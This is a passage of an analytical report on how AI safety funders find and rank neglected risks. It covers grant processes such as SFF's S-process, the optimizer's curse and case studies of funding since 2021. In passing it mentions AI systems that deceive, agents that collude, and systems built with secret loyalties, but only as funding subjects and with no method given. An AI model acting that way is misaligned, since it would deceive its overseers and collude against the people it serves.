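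The EU AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. A fixed date like this is a better reason to hurry than a general belief that AI is moving fast, because a test finished late may be much less useful. The date also affects which gaps the funder finds. About 60% of the money went to tests of manipulation, where a law, a deadline and two capable organisations already existed. A slow loss of human influence has no such deadline, and this kind of grant would not go to a gap that no organisation has taken up.

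### Funds for a region or a deadline

The Astralis Foundation looks for gaps by region. It funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance work in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees, which may help it work with governments that distrust those companies.

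The Astralis Foundation does not take unsolicited requests, but in 2026 it ran a call for about $10 million of work on "middle powers", such as Japan, Canada and the Netherlands. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which Astralis wrote with Macroscopic, makes the case for funding this work. It argues that the United States and China will almost certainly build the first systems that can automate AI research, but that other countries host parts of the chip supply chain and could evaluate AI systems or verify agreements as neutral parties.

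The argument for a regional focus is mainly about importance. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, and Britain founded the first national AI safety institute, which other countries copied. These examples suggest that work outside the two leading countries can be influential, but they are weak evidence of neglect, since governments did the work. Muehlhauser's list lends some support by including important countries that funders have passed over. A regional focus is less useful for gaps that are the same everywhere, such as the lack of a reliable test for whether a model is honest. It can also lead funders to overlook countries that have little influence over AI but would suffer from its misuse.

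The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) looks for gaps that will soon close. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that it has made more than 150 grants since September of that year with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. That staff time covers roughly four grants a month, as well as raising the money and finding the projects.

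A fund like this can pay for something that a large foundation would approve too late. But it has no open application, so people outside Zhang's network may never come to his attention. It also publishes very little. Its website is a placeholder and it gives no itemised account of its spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps were real, or whether another funder would have filled them a month later. Writing a full justification first might take longer than the opportunity lasts, but the fund could publish its reasons afterwards. Until it does, donors have to trust Zhang's judgement and contacts. The fund is also poorly suited to work that needs ten years of support.

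### Open calls and prizes

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Finally, expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

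The number of applications is evidence that many researchers would work on alignment if someone paid them, but it does not show how many of the 740 or so unsuccessful projects were good. The 60 winners work in fields including economics, cognitive science and mathematics, so an open call can attract people whom a funder's own network would miss. However, it can only do this within its subject, so a call for alignment research will not produce a plan for de-escalating an international crisis. A government that partners with AI companies may also be an awkward sponsor for campaigns to restrict them.

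Unlike the projects on Muehlhauser's list, small projects do get proposed, but funders lack the time to look at them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field is about to receive billions of dollars but cannot assess its smaller opportunities well. Its organisers tested this with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. They received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but only 33 received money, an average of about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round, although other funders may have supported some of them later.

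Muehlhauser's claim is consistent with these hundreds of applications. Researchers can easily propose another study in a subject they know, but hardly anyone is in a position to propose a system for verifying treaties. In the same year, a funder can therefore have too little money for familiar research and too few founders for work like treaty verification, which a count of applications would not show unless it sorted them by subject.

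Funders can offer a prize to invite solutions without choosing a founder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced $5 million to $20 million in prize money for starting independently supervised inspections between rival AI companies. The fund has to define success before anyone begins, which is possible for an inspection but much harder for a project meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

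## How should money be divided when the estimates cannot be trusted?

Estimates of how much good a project would do per dollar all contain some error, and the highest estimate is often high because of its error. This is a problem for a funder who divides money among promising projects in the obvious way, by paying for those with the highest estimates first. Smith and Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis.

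### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten areas all have a true value of 5, and a funder's estimates err in either direction with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 8 on average, so a funder who chooses that area will expect 8 and get 5. With 100 equally good areas, the highest estimate would be about 10.

In this example the error does no harm, because all the areas are equally good. It matters if the funder turned down a well-understood project worth 6 for an area that appeared to be worth 8.

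A search for neglected areas is especially prone to this problem, because less is known about them and so the estimates have larger errors. Suppose five well-studied areas and five neglected ones all have a true value of 5. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the well-studied areas and 3 for the neglected ones, a neglected area will have the highest estimate about 87% of the time.

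The measure of neglect adds its own errors, and the area ranked most neglected is likely to be one where the map-maker missed some of the money. Suppose ten areas each receive $40 million a year, and a landscape map's figures are typically wrong by a factor of two. The area that looks most neglected will appear to receive about $14 million, which makes it look almost three times as neglected as it is. Real maps contain errors of this kind. For example, the Resolution grant is missing from Coefficient Giving's database.

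### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the funder's prior. If the errors and the true values both follow a bell curve, the adjustment is:

adjusted estimate = prior average + k × (estimate − prior average)

Here k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. A noisy estimate has a low k, so it moves a long way towards the average.

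Suppose areas are worth 5 on average, and their true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. A neglected area has an estimate of 8 with an error of 2, so k is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 5.6. A well-studied area has an estimate of 7 with an error of 1, so k is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 6, which now ranks it first. When all the errors are the same size, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order, but it still helps a funder compare the areas on the list with options outside it.

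The prior is hard to choose. If the true values vary with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the adjusted estimates are about 7.1 for the neglected area and 6.8 for the well-studied one, and the order reverses again. So the ranking depends on how much AI risks really differ in value, which nobody has measured. A funder who thinks a few areas are far better than the rest has reason to shrink high estimates less.

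A cheaper precaution is to have someone else re-estimate the top few areas without seeing the first scores. In the example with ten equal areas, fresh estimates of the top-scoring area would average 5, because nobody selected those estimates for being high. This doesn't work if both people share a mistaken assumption, which is a real danger in a field this small.

### Expected value and hits

A funder still needs a rule for using the adjusted estimates. The standard rule is to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results and fund whatever has the highest total. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) derives a version of this rule from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some measure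 of value. Wu and Dworkin note that common ways of reviewing proposals leave this measure implicit.

The practical argument for the rule is that a funder who makes many independent grants will do about as much good in total as the expected values suggest. But the theorem doesn't provide the probabilities, and the rule can give great weight to very small ones. Suppose $1 million buys a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. That would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than the 200 or so that the same money might save through bed nets. But nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from one in 100 million, which would save only 80 lives on average.

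Hits-based giving applies the same rule and accepts frequent failure. In his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few large successes pay for many failures. He was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failing. His examples of hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution. A funder who insisted on strong evidence or expert agreement would probably have missed some of these hits, and neglected areas usually lack both.

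Suppose a funder can make 20 safe grants that each do 3 units of good, or 20 risky ones that each have a 5% chance of doing 100. Together, the risky grants do 100 units of good on average, compared with 60 for the safe ones, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. For a funder that makes 100 such grants, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1%, so risky grants suit a large foundation better than a small donor.

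After 20 failures in a row, a funder also can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. If the true chance of a hit were 1%, the risky grants would do less good than the safe ones, and a run of 20 failures would happen 82% of the time. Venture capitalists eventually find out which of their companies made money, but a funder may never learn which grant prevented a catastrophe. A venture capitalist can also lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do harm worth more than the money spent.

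### A separate budget for each outlook

Some estimates differ because of disagreements about values or basic beliefs that more evidence won't settle soon. In another 2016 essay, *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky proposed putting substantial resources behind each worldview the funder finds plausible. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that the distant future matters most. A funder of work on AI risks might have one budget for preventing extinction and another for AI welfare.

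Separate budgets for each area limit the damage one bad estimate can do. If someone has overrated extinction work a hundredfold, the mistake can misdirect only the extinction budget. Dividing the money this way sacrifices little if returns diminish logarithmically. Cutting an area's funding from $100 million to $50 million loses the progress from one doubling, while giving the difference to an area that had only $1 million gains more than five doublings. Karnofsky also argued that working in several areas builds expertise that will be useful if the funder changes its mind.

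Someone who maximises expected value will object that the split can waste money. If a marginal dollar does a thousand times as much good in extinction work, each dollar in the other budget does only a thousandth of the good it could. The shares are also hard to justify. The method doesn't determine whether AI welfare should get 5% or 30%, and splitting one outlook into two similar ones could double its share.

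Separate budgets can even do less good by every outlook's standards than a shared plan would. Suppose a funder sets aside $5 million for each of two outlooks. Each outlook favours a different project, which does 10 units of good by that outlook's standards and none by the other's. A third project does 7 units by both standards for every $5 million it receives. If each budget goes to the project its outlook favours, the result is 10 units by each standard. If both budgets go to the third project, the result is 14 units by each standard.

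### A parliament of outlooks

Finding such compromises requires bargaining between the outlooks. In a moral parliament, an idea from philosophy, each outlook has delegates in proportion to how plausible the funder finds it, and the delegates decide together. Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool in which users choose the outlooks, the number of delegates and the rule for reaching a decision. In its Portfolio Builder Tool, users instead enter a budget, assumptions about the possible projects and their attitude to risk, and the tool suggests how to divide the money.

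The table shows an invented parliament of 100 delegates. Each outlook scores the projects from 0 to 10.

| Project | Extinction outlook (40 delegates) | Concentrated-power outlook (35) | AI-welfare outlook (25) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Research on AI sentience | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.25 |

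If the funder follows only the outlook with the most weight, all the money goes to alignment research. If it uses the weighted average, all the money goes to audits, which would also beat either alternative in a majority vote. If it divides a $10 million budget among the outlooks by weight and spends each share on that outlook's top choice, the shares are $4 million, $3.5 million and $2.5 million.

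The weighted average also assumes that a 10 means the same amount of good under every outlook. Someone who expects trillions of digital minds might say that the AI-welfare scores should be ten times as high. Sentience research would then average about 26 and rank first by a wide margin. Voting avoids this problem because it uses only the order of preferences, but it ignores how strong they are.

These tools are therefore best for finding out which assumptions matter. If audits win under most rules and most plausible numbers of delegates, a funder can support them without settling the philosophical questions. But a parliament that uses inflated estimates will still overrate the same projects, so the funder needs to shrink the estimates first.

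### When even the sign is unknown

The remedies so far assume someone can make at least a rough estimate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost any action has effects that continue for centuries, and together these could easily outweigh those we can foresee.

Greaves thinks some of these cases are harmless. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver and so change which children are born and what they go on to do. But we have no reason to think these distant effects are more likely to be bad than good, so they cancel out in expectation. In the hard cases, we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness.

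Much work on AI could turn out to do either good or harm. A better method for detecting deception by AI systems could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make companies confident enough to deploy dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a careful funder can say only that this project's long-run value lies somewhere between −40 and +60, and that another project's lies between −30 and +50. Neither is clearly better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a certain benefit of 1 to the first would make it the better choice, but here it still wouldn't be clearly better. Such pairs may have no correct ranking, and scoring each project to one decimal place would hide this.

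One reply is that the funder should make a best guess, because it has to spend the money on something and any choice implies a view about the long-run effects. But a forced guess may be arbitrary, and two equally reasonable people could disagree about whether those effects are good or bad. Another is to ignore effects that nobody can estimate. This would make decisions easier, but it is hard to defend if those effects are most of what matters.

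In a later talk, Greaves said she was most sympathetic to a third reply, which is to choose work that aims directly at improving the long-run future. Reducing the chance of extinction, for example, seems more likely to have good long-run effects than an intervention chosen for its short-run benefits. That helps when an intervention does reduce the risk. But Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was also meant to reduce long-run risk, and people still disagree about whether it did good or harm.

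Cluelessness seems to be less of a problem for narrow comparisons. If two teams offer to build the same incident-reporting body, most of the unknown long-run effects will be the same for both, so the funder can reasonably choose the more competent team. The funder has much less reason to trust a ranking that puts incident reporting above research on AI welfare.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides money without requiring its evaluators to agree on an estimate. It calls its method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it.

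Each evaluator reads the applications and draws a curve for each applicant showing how the value of a further dollar falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then gives the evaluators turns, each time giving money to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The evaluators look at the results, discuss the applications and revise their curves until the last meeting. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs. The funders can also change the final amounts.

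Suppose two evaluators each have $300,000 to allocate and take turns allocating $100,000 at a time, starting with the first evaluator. Each number is the value an evaluator places on an applicant's first, second or third $100,000.

| Applicant | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Result with turns | Result with averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 4 | 5, 4, 3 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
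| C | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

Evaluator 1 funds A twice and then B, because A's third $100,000 is worth only 4 to this evaluator. Evaluator 2 spends all three turns on C. Half the money therefore goes to C, which Evaluator 1 considers worthless. If the algorithm had averaged the two curves, B would have received the most, because both evaluators quite like it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result. In its announcement for the second half of that year, it explains that its process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, and that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion (SFF, 2023). This is a form of hits-based giving. Averaging the evaluators' opinions would penalise an unusual project that only one of them understands, and work on neglected risks may well depend on such evaluators.

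But the rule is also prone to the optimizer's curse. Suppose six evaluators assess a project worth 5, each with an independent error of 2. On average, the most enthusiastic evaluator will value it at about 7.5, and that person's money pays for it. SFF partly corrects for this with a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025 it directed about a tenth of the money.

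The curves can also show other donors where more money would go. After the 2025 round, SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. The curves are less suitable for a project that needs, say, $5 million before it can achieve anything, because the value of its first dollars depends on whether the rest follow.

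Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process in which people who want to fund the same project share the cost. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives the example of one funder who would support a project up to $100,000 and another who would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. This reduces the temptation to hold back and let someone else pay. However, evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to recommend spending and to sound persuasive. The platform gives participants no way to block one another's grants.

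### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

SFF's main round has three groups of evaluators. Since 2024, the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have had their own evaluators, who focus on those values. In 2026 there were twelve evaluators, and Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. The table compares SFF's estimates with the amounts recommended, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 amounts from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

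| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended | 2026 estimate | 2026 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 3.58 | none | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Freedom Track received nearly eight times the top of its $2–4 million estimate and about half of all the money. A second funder can't fully explain the excess, since Tallinn's own $34.10 million already exceeded the top estimate for the entire round. The Freedom Track had also far exceeded its estimate in 2025, yet SFF used the same estimate again.

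The track totals show whose evaluators directed the money, but they do not establish that $31 million went to work on freedom, because evaluators can recommend any eligible application. In 2025, Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million that year, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that evaluators had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinction meant less.

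The totals also don't show which evaluators valued which applicants. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.607 million, all but $46,000 of it from Freedom Track evaluators. The Main Track evaluators may have placed little value on the institute, or they may have seen that others were already funding it and spent their share elsewhere. In the worked example, evaluator 2 gives B nothing despite valuing its first $100,000 at 6.

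The totals show how much depended on a few people. The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each of the six on the Main Track. The funders may have trusted these three more, or the three may have found more they considered worth funding. In either case, errors they shared would have affected half the round.

The round also had problems with grants that might do harm. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, can refuse to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In September 2026 its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go through.

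Part of the confusion concerned a panel of nine outside organisations, which SFC asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the panel only gives advice and that Ashkie takes responsibility for the error. In October SFF also withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, after paying out an earlier, smaller grant.

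The S-process itself offers little protection against harmful grants, because an evaluator who objects to a grant can only decline to contribute to it. In the worked example, C would receive $300,000 even if evaluator 1 believed it does serious damage. Someone outside the algorithm must therefore be able to reject a grant, and evaluators need to know who that is before the round begins.

Outside advice is a sensible check, but this panel is not fully independent because SFC invited organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. Of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation received recommendations in the 2025 round. The panel's members know the field well, but they may compete with the applicants they judge. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative but keeps each organisation's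 answers confidential, which encourages frankness but makes conflicts of interest harder to spot.

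## What happened to AI risks once called neglected?

Public records show at least part of what happened to five AI risks after funders and researchers called them neglected. The claims date from between 2021 and 2026, so some of these risks have had years to attract money and others only months.

### Theft of model weights

RAND (2024) warned that protecting model weights would take much more investment than AI companies seemed likely to make by default. It based this on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

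RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while someone who stole such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. That gives companies a reason to protect their weights, but they mostly consider their own losses, and a stolen model could also endanger the public. Weight security can therefore receive a lot of money and still get much less than it needs. Measuring neglect as one divided by spending would miss this shortfall.

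It is unclear how much money followed, because companies' security budgets are mostly private and Coefficient Giving's published totals combine security with technical research and field-building. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize is partly aimed at lab leaks, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

RAND's claim still seems to hold for some specific tools. RAND listed confidential computing among its urgent priorities, and Muehlhauser's list of gaps still includes software that would let companies use confidential computing throughout development and deployment. RAND thought companies could adopt most of the urgent measures within about a year. It expected defences against the most capable attackers to take perhaps five years, so it is too early to say whether that effort has failed.

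### AI-enabled concentration of power

In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that introduced the report, called the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI systems "but much more neglected". It added that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, neglect would still make a strong case for working on it. That is correct if work on coups receives less than a tenth as much money as work on AI takeover, assuming logarithmic returns and equal tractability.

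The claim was based on argument and threat models, and the post gives no spending figures. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, build systems with secret loyalties, or keep the most capable systems to themselves.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round for work on extreme power concentration, worth $4 million. The following year, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Two grants at the top of that range would total $6 million, more than the whole earlier round. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, but the total awarded is not public. In September,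 a German investor committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers about six subjects, including power concentration.

Longview still describes the problem as one of the most neglected of our time. In its call, it also acknowledges that most of the twelve areas already have active research communities, and asks them to take much more capable AI seriously. The claim of neglect therefore probably still holds for work aimed directly at AI-enabled coups, but it is doubtful for surveillance or military AI as a whole.

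### The possible moral status of AI systems

In 2025 Longview launched its Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. The Longview officer who announced it in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* referred to the area's "stark neglectedness" and said only a few dozen people worked on it full time. This headcount was informal, but someone could check it later. Because nobody knew which approaches would work, the consortium planned to try several.

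The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes the consortium's call as the first large one specifically for this work. The total awarded is not public, but Longview Philanthropy had about $2.5 million of vetted projects that it could not fund. In 2026 Longview opened another call, which offers research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year and project grants. The newsletter also reports that Good Ventures seems open to supporting such work. But The Navigation Fund, one of the original partners, has transferred its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

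AI companies also began to act. Anthropic hired a welfare researcher, had an outside group assess one of its models and gave models a way to leave distressing conversations. Researchers at Google organised a conference on AI consciousness. Few of these activities would appear in a grants database.

Estimates of total funding for AI welfare could depend heavily on whether they include the Astera Institute's brain research. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade studying how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. Including that would add about $60 million a year, probably far more than all the grants specifically for AI welfare combined. But nobody knows how much research on brains will help anyone judge whether an AI system can suffer.

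Longview still thinks the field of digital minds research is at least ten times too small, but its view of where the gaps are has become more specific. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* says that the question of whether AI systems could experience anything as good or bad is especially neglected compared with the question of whether they are conscious. The post also reports a lot of progress in the past year on whether models can describe their own internal states.

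Some people think there are good reasons to spend little on AI consciousness. The head of Microsoft AI argued in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of it, and a writer at the Brookings Institution thought other challenges deserved scarce resources more.

### Risks from many interacting AI agents

Here, funding came before most of the published arguments for it. In May 2021 Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to the new Cooperative AI Foundation. Four months later, Macroscopic committed $3 million to help establish a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum entry *Polaris Ventures* (another of Macroscopic's former names).

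The commitment fits Macroscopic's interest in cooperation between AI systems, which the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes as a way to reduce existential risks from conflict. Macroscopic also funds work on AI welfare, so it has helped fund two of these five cases.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says it chooses work by importance, neglectedness and tractability. But it judges neglectedness by whether the work would probably happen anyway, which is a test of counterfactual impact. A subject with little total spending may therefore not count as neglected if several research groups are competing on it, because one of them will probably solve the problem without the foundation's help.

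In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which argues that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that a single system cannot, for instance by colluding. In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in a funding call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities: realistic test environments, research on how agents behave in groups, secure identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents.

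The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that market forces will solve some of these problems but not others. Applicants have to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve theirs, so the funders assess neglect for each project. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the maximum award of $1 million, or 33 at the lower tier's limit of $300,000.

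The field is less neglected than in 2024, when Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it from three leading companies. It may still be too small for the number of agents companies expect to deploy. The funders planned to name the winners in autumn 2026, but the bulletin had found no announcement by 1 November. The largest sum in this history is still the $15 million that one donor committed five years earlier.

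### The effects of advanced AI on animals

AI could help replace factory farming, or make it cheaper and harder to end. Several people have called this subject neglected. A summary in Dickens's report puts its share of AI safety resources at under 5%, and *Request for proposals for AI x animals* says very little work is under way.

Abramovitch and Austin (April 2026) argue in *Manifund's Falcon Fund* that the overlap between AI safety and animal welfare is neglected because of how funders divide their work. They say AI safety funders mostly ignore what happens to animals, while animal welfare funders assume the world in ten years will look much like today's. Each group can make sensible choices within its own field and still leave the overlap unfunded. The argument is plausible, but it comes from people launching a fund to fill that gap.

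Little money has followed. The Falcon Fund covers animal welfare generally, with a particular interest in AI. By late September it had given $140,000 in five grants and was offering $500,000 more in a renewed call for proposals. According to the bulletin, the fund's page had 17 proposals on 1 November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also ran an animal welfare round of $2 million to $4 million, but the round was not specific to AI and its results were still pending.

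"Under 5%" is also a loose limit. Five per cent of the roughly $566 million in the bulletin's 2025 column is about $28 million, more than fifty times what the Falcon Fund was offering. If the true figure were $1 million, "under 5%" would be correct, but the limit would be 28 times too high. On the available evidence, the case for continued neglect is strongest here, although no one has published a full count.

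Rules have changed slightly, despite little visible funding. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider. Animal advocacy groups had recommended this in consultations.

### The five cases compared

| Risk | Who called it neglected, and when | Known money | Unknown | Still neglected in late 2026? |
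|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | RAND, 2024 (underinvestment) | Inspection prize of $5–20 million, only partly relevant | Company spending; grants for weight security | Yes, for some specific tools |
| Concentration of power | Forethought, April 2025 | $4 million round known by September 2025; Longview call, closed July 2026 | Total awarded in Longview's call; GTR's share for this risk | Probably, for work on AI-enabled coups |
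| Moral status of AI systems | Longview, 2025 | Longview calls in 2025 and 2026; $2.5 million of vetted projects unfunded after the first | Totals awarded; company spending | Probably, especially research on good and bad experiences |
| Interacting AI agents | Cooperative AI Foundation, after its 2021 launch | $15 million and $3 million in 2021; up to $10 million in June 2026 | Awards from the 2026 call; company spending | Less than before |
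| Effects on animals | Dickens, date not established; Abramovitch and Austin, April 2026 | $140,000 by September 2026; $500,000 on offer | Other funders' spending; results of a $2–4 million general animal round | Yes, on the available evidence |

These sums are not directly comparable, and their total would not show how much has been spent. Macroscopic's $15 million was a commitment to an organisation, the joint call's $10 million is an upper limit, and the Falcon Fund's $140,000 is money it had already given.

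### What made attention grow?

None of these five efforts seems to have started from a ranking of many risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation used the standard three factors to choose its work, but it already had a donor. Longview applied broad judgements of importance and neglect. Formal rankings may still have influenced funders privately, or helped them defend decisions they had already made.

A committed donor seems to have mattered most for interacting agents, partly through the research it funded. Macroscopic funded an organisation that could hold workshops, support researchers and eventually publish a report. The joint call names that report as one of three papers that inspired it, along with one from Google DeepMind and one from ARIA.

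A persuasive paper is the most likely reason that concentration of power gained funders' attention. Longview's call describes three ways power could become concentrated, which closely match the three in Forethought's report. This suggests that Forethought's ideas shaped the call, but Longview might have run one anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up its Freedom Track in 2024, before Forethought's report appeared.

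Incidents played a smaller part than one might expect. RAND noted that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, but it was mainly concerned about future models, whose theft would do more damage. Google DeepMind's announcement on interacting agents cites earlier research and the expected spread of agents, but no particular accident. The Cooperative AI Foundation posted its lessons from recent incidents on 26 August 2026, eleven weeks after the call opened. Such incidents may play a larger part in later grants.

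Companies helped persuade funders and journalists to take AI welfare seriously. Anthropic had supported a 2024 report on the subject before it hired its welfare researcher, so the influence probably went both ways.

Part of the increase came from growth in the whole field. The bulletin's total for 2026 is more than three times its total for 2025, though some of that rise comes from gaps in the 2025 column. If total funding tripled, a risk whose share stayed the same would receive three times as much money. A funder would have to show that the risk's share had grown before crediting a paper or an exercise with any increase beyond that.

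The animal case had a report, an argument and a fund but no large donor ready to act, and it drew little visible money. It is also the newest of the funding efforts, so a comparison in 2028 might look different.

### Forgotten risks and unmeasured results

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember risks that later became prominent. If funders had called 50 risks neglected and only five had attracted money, a history of those five would suggest that calling a risk neglected nearly always attracted money. A fair test would start with an old list of supposedly neglected risks and follow every entry, including those that nobody mentions any more. Adding one case that attracted little money only slightly reduces the bias, since people still remember that one too.

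Even if attention increased, the danger may not have fallen. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to interact soon. If agents spread faster than researchers learn to control them, spending and danger will both rise. Spending can also rise because a risk has become more obvious.

RAND's five security levels offer a possible way to measure progress on protecting model weights. An auditor could use them to check whether a company's weights had become harder to steal, regardless of how much the company had spent. But a company could move up a level and be no safer if attackers improved just as quickly. AI welfare has no comparable scale, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a system is suffering.

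### How a label goes stale

In the earlier example, if funding doubled only in the $10 million area, its fortyfold advantage over the $400 million area would fall to twentyfold. If funding doubled in both areas, the ranking would still be correct, but the next dollar would do half as much good in either area, so an old estimate of what a grant will achieve would be twice as high as it should be.

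Old data make this worse. Suppose a landscape map's figures are a year old and a new project takes another year to start. If the smaller area's funding doubles each year while the larger area's stays flat, the smaller area's advantage will have fallen from the fortyfold shown on the map to tenfold by the time the project starts.

Some funders are growing even faster. The bulletin's estimates for Longview and Macroscopic both more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. If the two raised their spending on every risk in proportion, a 2025 estimate based on their grants would now overstate neglect by a factor of 3.3. But Macroscopic's 2026 figure, $100 million, is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. According to Idealist's profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, that sum also includes investments. The increase for AI risks could therefore be much smaller,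 and a funder who assumed it had tripled might overlook a funding gap that still exists.

Funding can also shrink or end. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. Its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. A funding map from 2024 would therefore overstate current funding for this kind of early-stage work, unless newer funds have replaced it.

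People who call a risk neglected often have a reason to keep doing so. Longview wants applicants, researchers want grants, and a new fund wants donors. They may be right, but they are unlikely to be the first to say that a field has enough money. They can also keep the label by applying it to a narrower question, as Longview did when it singled out good and bad experiences within research on digital minds. This narrowing may reflect real progress elsewhere in the field.

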